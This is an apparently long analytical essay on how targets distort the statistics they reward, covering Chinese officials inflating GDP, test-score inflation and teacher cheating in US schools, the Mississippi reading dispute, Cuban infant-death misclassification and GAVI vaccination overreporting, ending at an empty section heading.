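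Caixin Global's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* (2018) reports that, under pressure from the central government, several provinces and cities admitted to inflating output, revenue and GDP. Inner Mongolia's revised GDP was about 11 per cent lower than the previous year's official figure and Liaoning's about 22 per cent lower. The tax method had given overstatements of 15 and 9 per cent respectively. Wei Xiong, who later co-wrote *Taming Cycles*, pointed out that the admissions aren't neutral evidence either, because new leaders could blame disgraced predecessors and claim more money from Beijing if their provinces looked poorer. Some of these regions also admitted to inflating their tax revenue, so even the tax data used to check GDP were not entirely reliable.

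Xiong also recalled the worst case of false reporting in modern China, when regional leaders exaggerated their grain harvests during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to industrialise quickly. The state may have taken too much grain from the countryside as a result, and it kept exporting grain in 1959 and 1960 while people starved. Xiong doubts that anything so deadly could happen now, because the government has many other sources of information.

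### What happened when cheating became riskier

In 2009 the National Bureau of Statistics and other central bodies increased the punishment for falsifying economic data. The rules applied everywhere, but falsification was more likely to be caught in the roughly 40 per cent of counties that had survey teams answering to the national bureau. The bureau had set up these teams in 2005 for ordinary surveys, so it had not chosen the counties based on whether they falsified data. Nian (2024) compared counties with and without teams, before and after 2009, in *Essays on the Political Economy of Development*.

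In counties with teams, the overstatement of growth fell by 0.58 percentage points relative to other counties, or about 5 per cent of reported growth. Most offenders received only a warning or a black mark on their record, but this seems to have been enough to deter overstatement. Nian attributes the effect to officials' concern for their reputation, because the fall did not depend on their promotion prospects and appeared even where the same officials stayed in office.

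Officials in the monitored counties then put more effort into the real economy. Bank lending increased, more firms opened, and residents trusted local officials more. Nian found no sign that officials borrowed recklessly instead. This is encouraging, because officials who could no longer invent growth might have turned to wasteful construction. The 2009 reform suggests that some of them had been inventing growth instead of doing useful work. However, Nian measured overstatement as the difference between reported growth and growth in night-time light, so the finding on overstatement depends on the accuracy of the light data.

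Bypassing local offices can also reduce manipulation. Zhang, Wang and Tang (2025), in *How can governments mitigate statistical data manipulation?*, studied a reform under which firms send their figures directly to the national bureau. They looked for made-up numbers using Benford's law, the pattern that about 30 per cent of the numbers in many genuine datasets begin with a 1. Manipulation declined after the reform, although Hsieh and colleagues note that local governments can still pressure the firms.

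### Night lights and their limits

Researchers who distrust official GDP compare it with something that rises with it and that nobody has reason to fake. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, used electricity and found that when local leaders change, reported GDP growth jumps more than electricity does. Satellite images taken at night allow the same kind of check worldwide.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, applied it to 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. If all governments reported honestly, a given increase in light should go with about the same increase in reported GDP everywhere, after allowing for differences in what countries produce. Martinez found a larger increase in autocracies, and estimated that they overstate growth by about 35 per cent. In the Becker Friedman Institute's example, a government reports growth of 2.7 per cent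 when the true rate is 2 per cent. An earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), shows that the discrepancy is larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth or before elections.

Martinez also looked at the components of GDP. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explains that autocratic governments exaggerate public investment and government consumption, but avoid inflating what outsiders can verify, such as international trade, which the partner country also records. China's provinces followed a similar pattern. Nobody audited their reports of investment projects, and by 2016 their combined investment figures exceeded the national total by about 13 per cent of GDP.

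Night lights are a crude measure, though. A steelworks shines more brightly than an accountancy firm with the same output, so lights may miss growth in services, which now make up more than half of the Chinese economy. Martinez allowed for differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electrification, but autocracies and democracies may also differ in ways he could not measure. The satellite series ends in 2013 and has a break in 2010, when the satellite changed. The 35 per cent figure is an average across autocracies, so it can't simply be applied to China.

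For China, night lights do not clearly point to exaggerated growth figures. One version of Hsieh and colleagues' prediction, which includes night lights, gives average growth of 13.4 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013, before adjusting for inflation, against 13.3 per cent in the official figures. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin also used night lights in a 2017 paper titled *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*. Eswar Prasad, who used to work on China at the International Monetary Fund, also suspected an undercount, because official statisticians had previously found a few extra percentage points of GDP when they updated their survey of services.

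Chang and colleagues caution against treating China's smooth growth as proof of invented figures, as critics often do, because officials who borrow and build whenever growth dips will also produce a smooth series. They doubt that false reporting alone could have kept growth so steady from 2011 to 2019. Rogoff remains suspicious of the official statistics and notes that scholars in China are not free to question them. Satellite images of night lights cannot show how much of the growth was worth having, because a district with working street lamps looks prosperous from space even if it is empty.

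### Growth that people could feel

All this has to be weighed against one of the largest improvements in living standards on record. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people left extreme poverty during the decades in which officials competed over growth. Chinese welfare more than tripled between 1980 and 2007 at the rate Jones and Klenow estimated. An overstatement of one percentage point a year would not come close to cancelling these gains.

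The targets' contribution to China's growth is disputed. Yang attributes part of the growth to the central government, which succeeded in giving local politicians a reason to pursue it, and Xiong thinks the system was critical for raising capital. Fabrizio Perri, another participant in the discussion, suggested that the targets may have been harmless in the early years but not what drove growth, and pointed instead to the shift of resources from state firms to private ones. Every province had targets, so comparing provinces cannot show how China would have done without them.

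The early 2000s show that high stakes alone need not ruin an indicator. Between 2002 and 2008, officials were already competing for promotion on GDP growth, and growth still moved with firms' revenue and retail sales. A mayor could meet the target by doing things that people wanted, such as building the first good road to a port. By the 2010s, the target was harder to reach, the best projects had been built and credit was easier to get. This history fits Campbell's idea that damage grows with pressure, if pressure includes how hard the target is to meet as well as the size of the reward.

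### The campaign of 2026

In late February 2026 the Communist Party began a five-month campaign to correct officials' view of what counts as political achievement. According to *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* (Chen, 2026), the campaign was aimed particularly at provincial governors and mayors and covered problems including debt, fraud and vanity projects. In March the legislature approved a growth target of 4.5 to 5 per cent, down from around 5 per cent in each of the previous three years.

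A lower target will ease the pressure on mayors only if provinces and cities lower theirs too. President Xi Jinping seems to have had this in mind when he threatened to hold to account those who "escalate targets layer by layer", as Xinhua's *Recalibrating officials' understanding of governance achievement* (2026) reports. Chang and colleagues would go further and judge local governments partly by household income and consumption. But Yang expects much of the distortion to persist under a new metric if officials still compete over a target.

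The authorities also promised to stamp out "invoice-driven" GDP. A local government offers rebates to shell companies that register and issue invoices in its area, so that business appears to boom. This is closest to selection, because the area can raise its reported output without anyone making anything new, just by changing which companies it counts.

Beijing has repeatedly tried to stop officials from falsifying figures. After the punishments of 2009 and the confessions of 2018, the statistics bureau promised "zero-tolerance punishment" in January 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Manipulation is the Worst Statistical Corruption... Emphasizing Government Credibility Damage*. In 2017 Xi praised Liaoning for reporting that its economy had shrunk, and called the honest figures "truly good-looking". Such praise will change little unless honest officials are also promoted, because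 a mayor who truthfully reports 4 per cent growth still has to compete with neighbouring mayors who report 5.

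## Test scores in American schools

Researchers had to check China's growth figures against tax receipts and satellite images. They can check American test scores more directly, because many pupils take both a state test that can decide their school's future and a national test of the same subject without those stakes.

### How state tests gained stakes

In the 1990s several states began to reward and punish schools according to their pupils' test scores, and Texas became the best-known example. Its pupils sat the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills in reading and maths in most years from third grade (age eight or nine), and had to pass it to finish high school. The scores also counted in evaluations of teachers and principals, and sometimes in their pay. Results improved so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". George W. Bush, the state's governor, presented the Texas system as a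 model when he ran for president, and in January 2002 he signed the No Child Left Behind Act, which spread the approach across the country.

The No Child Left Behind Act made states test pupils in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. States had to publish the share of pupils who reached a pass mark, called proficiency, and raise it to 100 per cent by 2014. Schools that took federal money for poor pupils and kept missing their yearly targets faced penalties, which began with letting pupils transfer and could end with replacing the staff. Each state wrote its own test and chose its own pass mark.

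The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the audit measure. Schools have little to gain by preparing for it, because it tests only a sample of pupils, gives each pupil only some of the questions, and reports no scores for individual pupils or schools. Trained administrators run the sessions, whereas Texas teachers gave the state test to their own classes.

### Texas on two tests

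In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the two tests over four-year periods. They measured the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores spread, so that they could compare tests with different scales. To give a sense of size, an experiment in Tennessee found that small classes raised third-graders' reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

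Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test and up to 0.15 on NAEP. The NAEP gains in Texas were roughly the same as those across the country. On NAEP, the gap between black and white pupils was about one standard deviation and growing slightly, while on the state test it was shrinking fast and by 1998 was about half as large.

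In fourth-grade maths, however, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national improvement, so some of the reported progress was real. Their gains on the state test were much larger still. Another team at the same research institute, RAND, found that Texas pupils tended to score higher on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere, and some people credited the state's testing regime. But high scores don't show how much pupils improved after the state attached stakes to its test.

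Klein and colleagues studied about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who sat the state tests and, a few weeks later, three other tests in maths and science. Pupils who did well on the state maths test tended to do well on the other maths test, with a correlation of 0.46. Between school averages, the correlation was only 0.02, although it should have been higher than for individual pupils because averaging removes much of the luck in their scores. Parents could have learned almost nothing from a school's state maths results about how its pupils did on the other maths test.

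Yet schools' average scores on the state maths test correlated strongly (0.85) with their average scores on the state reading test. This would make sense if some schools were better than others at preparing pupils for the state's tests, whatever the subject. The result is a warning sign, but it can't be treated as an estimate for the state because the 20 schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample.

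### Predictable questions

Texas published the questions after each exam, and the next year's exam used similar wording, graphics and question types. So teachers could drill pupils in the format, and many reported spending a lot of class time on it. Such drilling is a form of diversion, and some of what pupils learn from it is useful only for the state test.

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, tested this explanation by comparing individual questions on the Texas test and NAEP. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's written answers and use of calculators and rulers, did not explain why state scores had risen faster. Differences in the skills tested and the format of the questions explained it for fourth-graders but not for eighth-graders. Jacob also found considerable score inflation in other states with quite different tests, so the problem is unlikely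 to have been just a badly designed exam in Texas.

### Pupils near the pass mark and pupils left out

A pass rate also gives schools a reason to favour pupils just below the pass mark. If the mark is 60, a teacher who brings a child from 58 to 61 raises the school's pass rate, while one who brings a child from 20 to 45 does not. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this effect in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They used pupils' earlier scores to predict how those pupils would have scored without accountability rules, then compared the predictions with the actual results after the city introduced its own rules in 1996 and again after No Child Left Behind.

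Pupils in the middle of the range did better than predicted in both reading and maths, but the weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The middle group's higher scores may well reflect better teaching, so it would be a mistake to count them as a failure of the policy. But the No Child Left Behind Act had given schools a reason to neglect the weakest pupils.

Schools can also raise their averages by keeping weak pupils out of the test. In Houston, schools put more pupils into special education, where their scores did not count. According to Skeptic's *The Mississippi Miracle* (2026), El Paso superintendent Lorenzo Garcia made low-scoring ninth-graders transfer, leave, repeat the year or skip a grade so that they would miss the tenth-grade test, and he was eventually arrested. Houston's recent gains of 17 points in biology and 23 in algebra are at least partly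 due to the district moving thousands of pupils into easier courses, which delayed the exams for many of those likely to do badly.

Changes in which pupils are tested can also distort NAEP, the audit measure. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP over time, while the country as a whole excluded fewer. More Texas pupils were also dropping out or repeating grades. Even the modest NAEP gains in Texas may therefore be slightly overstated.

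### Cheating

Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to detect this, using years of test results from Chicago. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained unlikely patterns. For example, if half a class gives the same answers to a run of hard questions but does badly on easier ones, a teacher may have filled in the matching answers.

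Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Chicago then retested some of the classes under closer supervision, a more direct check than most studies of distortion receive. Scores fell sharply in the classes that their method had flagged for cheating, but held up in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers.

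Cheating on this scale cannot explain much of the score inflation across a whole state. If 5 per cent of classes cheat, and each adds a full school year of progress to its scores, the average rises by only a twentieth of a year. The method will have missed cautious cheats, but there would have to be far more of them than the ones it caught to explain gains like those in Texas.

In some districts, cheating was much more common. Atlanta's superintendent, Beverly Hall, had won national praise for rising scores and had put principals under heavy pressure to meet targets. State investigators noticed that in some classrooms an extraordinary number of answers had been changed from wrong to right. In 2011 they reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators. Some teachers had met to correct the answer sheets together. A jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering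 in 2015, shortly after Hall died without standing trial.

Richard Phelps, a critic of the research on testing, argues in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) that lax security inflates scores, whatever the stakes, and that most of the research is wrong to blame the stakes. His evidence comes from the 1980s, when John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, discovered that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Districts bought the tests from publishers and ran them themselves, so they could look at the questions in advance, use the same version year after year and give pupils extra time. All but one of the tests that Cannell studied carried no official rewards or penalties.

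This is a good reason not to trust a second test just because nothing official depends on it, but it is a less convincing defence of high stakes. Superintendents could still boast about the results, so the tests mattered to the people who controlled them. Jacob and Levitt also found that cheating responded to incentives within a single city. Cheating probably depends on both stakes and security, since a teacher needs a reason to cheat and an opportunity. Indonesia later removed much of the opportunity by moving exams onto computers. The objection mostly does not apply to NAEP, because a school's own teachers do not run it, but a test that a district buys and marks itself would be a poor audit measure.

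### What pupils gained

NAEP, the audit measure, has also provided some of the best evidence that targets did good. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, used NAEP scores to compare states that had their own penalties before the Act, such as Texas, with states that had none. The Act changed less in the first group, so if it helped, scores should have improved more in the second, relative to earlier trends.

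Dee and Jacob estimate that by 2007 the No Child Left Behind Act had raised fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP, the national assessment, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, nearly as much as small classes had raised reading scores in Tennessee. There were also signs of improvement in eighth-grade maths, particularly among pupils who had been doing badly. They found no such gain in reading. The estimate assumes that the two groups of states they compared would have kept to their earlier trends without the Act, and a maths test can't show whether pupils lost out in history or music. But teachers had little reason to drill pupils for NAEP, so most of the gain in maths was probably real.

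*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), by David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues, followed Texas pupils from the 1990s into adulthood. Texas rated its high schools and kept raising the pass rate they needed to avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing". A school could therefore be safe from that rating one year and at risk of it the next, which let the researchers compare pupils at the same school under different amounts of pressure.

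Pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating got higher scores on the state test. Years later, they were more likely to have gone to college and to have completed a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. These later outcomes are an unusually good check on the scores, because the state did not rate schools on them and principals could not fake former pupils' wages. The pressure on these schools came from the same test on which Klein and colleagues had found inflated gains, so a target can cause real improvement even when the scores exaggerate it.

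The same indicator and state rules that helped weak pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating harmed them at schools close to a higher one. Pressure to win the higher rating brought no overall benefit, and weak pupils at these schools went on to get less education and earn less. The schools had placed more of them in special education, which took their scores out of the pass rate. A school close to a higher rating could reach it this way because it had fewer failing pupils. A school in danger of the lowest rating usually had so many that it needed to teach some of them to pass.

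### Mississippi's fourth-graders

In Mississippi, people are arguing over gains on NAEP itself. *Yes, Virginia, There Was a Mississippi Miracle* (von Hippel and Hogan, 2026) reports that average fourth-grade reading scores there rose by 11 points between 2013 and 2019, taking the country's poorest state from 49th place to 29th. The state passed a reading law in 2013. It retrained teachers in methods that emphasise phonics (sounding words out from their spelling), sent coaches to weak schools and tested young children's reading three times a year. From 2015 it also made third-graders who failed a reading test repeat the year, with some exemptions, so children repeating third grade were left out of NAEP's fourth-grade sample.

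Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, argue that this explains most of the improvement. If scores follow a bell curve and the lowest-scoring share p disappears, then

rise in average = height of the curve at the cut-off ÷ (1 − p)

measured in standard deviations. Removing the bottom 10 per cent gives 0.175 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.19, which is roughly 7 points on NAEP. Mississippi held back between 7 and 10 per cent of third-graders in several recent years, and some younger children as well. Wainer and colleagues put the total effect at 0.25 standard deviations or more.

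The arithmetic is right, but the pupils held back still enter fourth grade a year later. Suppose a state has 100 pupils in each year group. In fourth grade, 90 would score 220 and the other 10 would score 160. The state then starts making the weakest 10 repeat third grade once.

| Fourth-graders tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before the rule: 90 at 220 and 10 at 160 | 214 |
| First year: 90 at 220 | 220 |
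| Later years, if repeating teaches them nothing: 90 at 220 and 10 at 160 | 214 |
| Later years, if repeating adds 15 points: 90 at 220 and 10 at 175 | 215.5 |

The average rises by 6 points in the first year, although nobody reads any better. A year later another 10 pupils are held back, but the previous 10 now take the test. The only remaining increase is 1.5 points, from whatever those pupils gained in the extra year. Even this slightly overstates the state's progress, because they are a year older than their classmates. To keep the full 6 points, the state would have to hold back a growing share of pupils, or hold back more just before each NAEP test.

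Mississippi did not do this before the 2024 test. According to Wainer and colleagues' figures, it held back 2,958 third-graders in 2021–22 and 2,287 in 2022–23. The second group was missing from fourth grade in 2024, but most of the first group should have arrived by then, so more held-back pupils were entering the grade than were missing from it.

Noah Spencer, whose 2024 study had credited the law with raising scores by 0.23 standard deviations, makes a similar point about earlier years in *Last post on the estimated effects of Mississippi school reforms*. The fourth-graders of 2015 had left third grade before the rule on holding pupils back took effect, so it cannot explain their scores. The rule could have affected the 2017 results most, because schools had held back 8.1 per cent of third-graders in 2014–15, up from 3.3 per cent the year before it took effect. Spencer attributes about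 22 per cent of the 2017 gain to holding pupils back, though he says the estimate depends on strong assumptions.

Later reviews mostly support him on selection. Camilli (2026), in *NEPC Review*, simulated the loss of an extra 2.4 per cent of pupils, most of them weak readers but not always the very weakest. The average score rose by about 1 point. The method used by Wainer and colleagues implies a rise of 9.2 points, because they ignored the pupils Mississippi already held back before the law and the return of those held back after it. Camilli puts the total gain at five to eight points, so selection accounts for a minority of it.

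Robinson and Wainer restated their case in *Skeptic* in May 2026 with some stronger arguments. The share of Mississippi's fourth-graders who took NAEP with help such as extra time rose from 1 to 12 per cent between 2003 and 2024. This probably raised some scores, though they do not estimate by how much. They also note that Mississippi's reading scores rose by 10 points in the decade before 2015 and by only 5 afterwards. In *Is U.S. Schooling in a Liberal Politics Education Crisis?*, Carnoy (2026) likewise traces much of the improvement to reforms before 2013 and considers the effect of holding pupils back an open question.

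The earlier rise weakens the case for the 2013 law. But The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager to declare Mississippi a myth* points out that it weakens the sceptics' case just as much, since a new rule for holding pupils back should have caused a sudden jump. It also notes that the reading score needed to reach the top tenth in Mississippi rose by 13 points between 2005 and 2024, and children repeating third grade are unlikely to have caused that.

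However, most of this improvement at the top was either shared with other states or came in other years. Neighbouring Louisiana had no such rule for third-graders. By Camilli's rough calculation, Mississippi's weak readers, at the tenth percentile, gained 10.6 points relative to Louisiana's between 2013 and 2019, while its strong readers, at the ninetieth, gained only 0.9. This pattern is what we would expect if the law helped weak readers, but also if holding them back had some effect on the scores, so it cannot settle the argument alone.

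Michigan's similar reading law allows a cleaner test of the measures other than holding pupils back. Walker, Nadal-Fernandez and Kilbride (2026), in *Estimating the Overall Effects of Statewide Early Literacy Policies*, studied the law in the years before its rule for repeating third grade took effect. Third-grade reading scores improved by 0.087 standard deviations, with no increase in the number of pupils held back. The effect was smaller than in Mississippi, but it shows that a state can raise reading scores with these measures without changing who sits the test.

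It is less clear which part of the package works. Canter (2026), an insider, writes in *Inside the Mississippi Marathon* that no single policy was responsible. An earlier federal programme that spent up to $900 million a year on similar teaching methods improved first-grade phonics but not third-grade comprehension. A randomised trial of the teacher training that Mississippi later adopted found no significant effect on second-grade comprehension.

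The gains also shrink as pupils get older, though parents presumably want their children to read well at 14 as well as at 10. Since 2005, Mississippi's reading scores have risen by 15 points in fourth grade but by only 2 in eighth grade. KQED's *Southern States Boost Early Reading, But Gains Stall in Middle School* reports the same pattern in Louisiana and Alabama. Early gains fade in many successful programmes, however, and Spencer finds that some of the law's effect on state tests lasts until at least seventh grade. Mississippi's eighth-grade scores have also fallen less than most since 2019.

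Camilli suspects that testing caused much of the rise in scores. In 2014–15 Mississippi's third-graders spent more than 11 hours on state tests, and many took several more set by their districts. A 2018 study found that teachers in two low-performing districts stopped teaching new material after the third quarter of the school year and drilled pupils for the tests every day. The state had also used NAEP's published frameworks to make its own test resemble the national one.

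NAEP results now matter more to the people who run school systems, too. Mississippi's superintendent became well known for the state's rise and went on to run Maryland's schools. Texas schools had been preparing for a different test, so a gain on NAEP was strong evidence that pupils had learned something more general. A gain is weaker evidence in Mississippi, because the state built its own test to resemble NAEP. Still, preparing children for a broad reading test may be good teaching, and nobody has shown that Mississippi's gains overstate what its pupils learned.

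## Life expectancy, infant deaths and other health targets

Health statistics might be harder to distort than test scores, because a death is easier to define than reading ability. Life expectancy, the best-known health statistic, has hardly been tested under pressure, because few people have had much to gain or lose from it. The documented distortions are in some of the counts it is based on, such as infant and accidental deaths, and in measures of what health services do, such as vaccinations and waiting times.

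### How life expectancy is calculated

Life expectancy at birth is not a forecast. Statisticians take the death rates at every age in a single year and work out how long babies would live on average if those rates never changed. They start with 100,000 imaginary babies. If 5 in every 1,000 die in their first year, 99,500 reach their first birthday. The death rate for one-year-olds then gives the number who reach their second, and so on until nobody is left. If people die on average halfway between birthdays, the result is

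life expectancy = ½ + share reaching age 1 + share reaching age 2 + share reaching age 3 + …

Demographers call this measure period life expectancy because it describes one period rather than the lives of any real generation. It drops in a pandemic year, even though babies born that year will live most of their lives after the pandemic.

An early death lowers life expectancy more than a late one because it takes away more years of life. Suppose that babies who survive infancy live to 77 on average. Preventing one infant death per 1,000 births then adds 77 ÷ 1,000 years to life expectancy, or about four weeks. An 80-year-old might have nine years left, so preventing one death at that age for every 1,000 people born adds only about three days. In rich countries, however, so few infants die that most of the recent gains have come from fewer deaths among older people.

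Governments have set goals for life expectancy. In the early 2000s England aimed to narrow the gap between the areas with the lowest life expectancy and the rest of the country by a tenth, but missed the target. China's health plan for 2030 aims for an average of 79 years. But there is no well-documented case in which officials' careers or large payments depended mainly on life expectancy. It changes slowly and has so many causes that it would be hard to reward or punish anyone for it. Life expectancy also counts toward some international indices, but a country's rank in an index is a weaker incentive than a promotion.

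### Cuba's infant deaths

Cuba's leaders regard infant mortality as a telling sign of their social policies' effect on people, according to *Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900-1959*. The official rate fell from 38.7 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1970 to 4.0 in 2018, below the American rate of 5.8 in 2017. In *Health Equity, Cuban Style*, Keck (2021), who runs an organisation for medical cooperation with Cuba, credits free primary care, an average of 14 check-ups per pregnancy and homes where women with high-risk pregnancies can stay. Keck also says that the state evaluates doctors on the health of their patients, which gives doctors a reason to lower the reported number of infant deaths as well as the actual number.

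Infant deaths include babies who die an hour after birth but not those who die an hour before it. In *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health*, Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017) divided late fetal deaths (of fetuses weighing at least 500 grams) by early newborn deaths (in the first week of life). The two have many causes in common, so they usually rise and fall together. In 2004 the ratio ranged from 1.04 to 3.03 in European countries with comparable records. In Cuba it was about 6, and it exceeded 4 in every year from 1996 to 2012. Cuba reported fewer newborn deaths per birth than the European average but about three times as many late fetal deaths.

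To correct the figures, Gonzalez and Gilleskie assumed that Cuba had reported the total of the two correctly, since a doctor can count a death around birth without deciding whether the baby was born alive. They also assumed that the true ratio, r, lay within the European range. Then

early newborn deaths = total deaths around birth ÷ (1 + r)

Cuba reported 1,675 late fetal and 271 early newborn deaths, 1,946 in all.

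| Ratio assumed | Early newborn deaths | Infant deaths per 1,000 live births |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 (as reported) | 271 | 5.79 |
| 3.03 (highest in Europe) | 483 | 7.45 |
| 1.80 (European median) | 685 | 9.04 |
| 1.04 (lowest in Europe) | 955 | 11.16 |

Cuba's odd ratio does not prove that anyone misreported deaths on purpose. Gonzalez and Gilleskie considered whether Cuba might count late abortions as fetal deaths, but its published definitions appear to exclude them. They also cite the anthropologist Katherine Hirschfeld, who documented cases of doctors underreporting infant deaths. The most likely explanation is that doctors with targets to meet misclassified deaths, though nobody has checked this against the individual records.

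*Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* (2018), by Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell, estimates in passages that Econlib reproduces that correcting the misreporting lowers men's life expectancy by 0.22 to 0.55 years. Multiplying the extra deaths in the table by 77 years each gives a slightly smaller fall, of 0.13 to 0.41 years. Both estimates put the error at less than seven months, in a life expectancy of nearly 80 years for both sexes together.

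Their larger estimate, a fall of 1.46 to 1.79 years, is much weaker. Cuba had 72.8 abortions for every 100 births, and they assumed that doctors had pressed women into 5 per cent of these to avoid risky births. That amounts to about 36 abortions per 1,000 births. Nearly half of these babies, if born, would have had to die in infancy to lower men's life expectancy by the additional 1.24 years. If a tenth had died, the additional fall would have been about a quarter of a year.

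Selection of this kind happens with or without pressure. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* reports that over 99 per cent of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the fetus's heart, and that many pregnancies end when the scan shows a serious defect. This lowers infant mortality by changing which babies are born. It is hard to call that a failure of the health system if the woman chose freely, but if her doctor pressured her in order to protect his figures, she suffered a serious harm while the infant mortality rate improved. Geloso, Berdine and Powell argue in *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes* that such coercion is common, and that doctors also confine some women to the maternity homes against their will. Much of their evidence comes from Hirschfeld's interviews, which can show that coercion occurs but not how often.

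In reply to the 2018 article, *The virtues of repression* (2018) pointed out that Cuba's health indicators remain excellent by global standards even after the corrections. Geloso and colleagues accept this, but they object partly to diversion, since Cuba does less well on maternal deaths than on infant deaths. Consistent with that objection, Keck reports 36 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 2017, about twice the American rate, although still among the lowest in Latin America.

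It is harder to say how much of Cuba's success came from its health policy. Mellace and Spruk (2026), in *Long-term health and human capital effects of massive investments in public health*, compared Cuba with a weighted mix of other countries in the Americas that had matched it before the 1961 reforms. They found infant mortality 15 to 29 per cent lower in Cuba. Bologna Pavlik and Geloso (2018), in *The Cuban Revolution and Infant Mortality*, used the same method and found that infant mortality at first rose relative to the comparison, then partly returned to trend. The smallest correction for misreporting in the table raises Cuba's rate by 29 per cent. If Mellace and Spruk's data were wrong by that much throughout, Cuba's infant mortality would be somewhere between 9 per cent lower and 9 per cent higher than their comparison. They used United Nations estimates, which are a little higher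 than Cuba's own, so the true error in their data is probably smaller.

Cuba's official infant mortality rate has since risen from 4.0 per 1,000 live births in 2018 to 9.9 in 2025. CEPR, a think tank in Washington, attributes the rise mainly to tighter American sanctions and calculates that about 1,800 fewer babies would have died if the rate had stayed at its 2018 level. Recording some deaths just after birth as fetal deaths can make a low rate look even lower, but it did not hide this increase, which the government published even though it was embarrassing.

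### Paying for vaccinations

In 2000, the board of GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, designed a scheme that paid governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments themselves reported the number of additional children.

Stephen Lim and colleagues compared these reports with household surveys in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (2008). In the 51 countries that received GAVI payments up to 2006, governments reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. At $20 per additional child, the survey figure would have entitled these countries to about $150 million, but GAVI had paid them $290 million.

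GAVI replied that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because mothers forget how often their children were vaccinated. That may well be true, but Lim and colleagues also found that the payments were associated with a significantly wider gap between reports and surveys, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for common trends. Forgetfulness could explain this only if mothers became more forgetful once the payments began. But the payments cannot explain the whole gap. Crabb's *Developing countries overstate vaccination coverage* reports that World Health Organization researchers had found exaggerated official figures in several countries for the 1990s, mostly before the scheme existed.

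GAVI's *Immunisation services support ISS update* put the possible overpayment at only $30 million to $40 million, in eight countries. GAVI objected that Lim and colleagues had mixed start-up grants with rewards and had included two countries that never received a reward. These are fair criticisms of the $290 million figure, but GAVI's lower figure relies on estimates by the World Health Organization and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which draw partly on governments' reports. HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged* quotes David Bishai, who called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a commentary on the study. A contributor at the Center for Global Development complained that Lim and colleagues had tested only one explanation for the gap.

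The effect of the payments can be tested by comparing the rewarded vaccine with vaccines that earned no money. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* matched 71 surveys with official figures for the rewarded vaccine and four others. Official coverage was typically 26 to 30 per cent above the surveys for all five, and the gap was no worse for the rewarded vaccine. This is evidence against officials inflating only the rewarded figure, but they may still have inflated the number of children reached, which would raise the figures for every vaccine. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, nevertheless conclude that governments misreported to GAVI. They contrast this with school enrolment in Africa, where schools misled their own governments after funding began to depend on pupil numbers.

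The scheme probably also did some good. Even using the survey figures and the full $290 million, GAVI paid about $39 for each additional child vaccinated, which is cheap for protection against three dangerous diseases. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* found that the quality of reporting improved in nine countries that auditors visited twice, and that coverage rose in eight of them. But there was no comparison group, and some of the additional children would have received the vaccine anyway. *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019) compared countries just poor enough to qualify for GAVI's aid with countries just too rich. Donated hepatitis B vaccine, enough for about 75 per cent of infants, raised vaccination rates by less than ten percentage points. That study covers GAVI's aid in general, not the $20 rewards,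 and the effect may have been larger in poorer countries.

GAVI suspended the payments while a team of experts reviewed them, and resumed them in March 2009 in all but seven countries. GAVI reports that the experts wanted to keep the rewards but calculate them from World Health Organization and UNICEF estimates. They also wanted part of each reward to depend on the proportion of children vaccinated, because population growth can raise the number of vaccinated children even while coverage falls.

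### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

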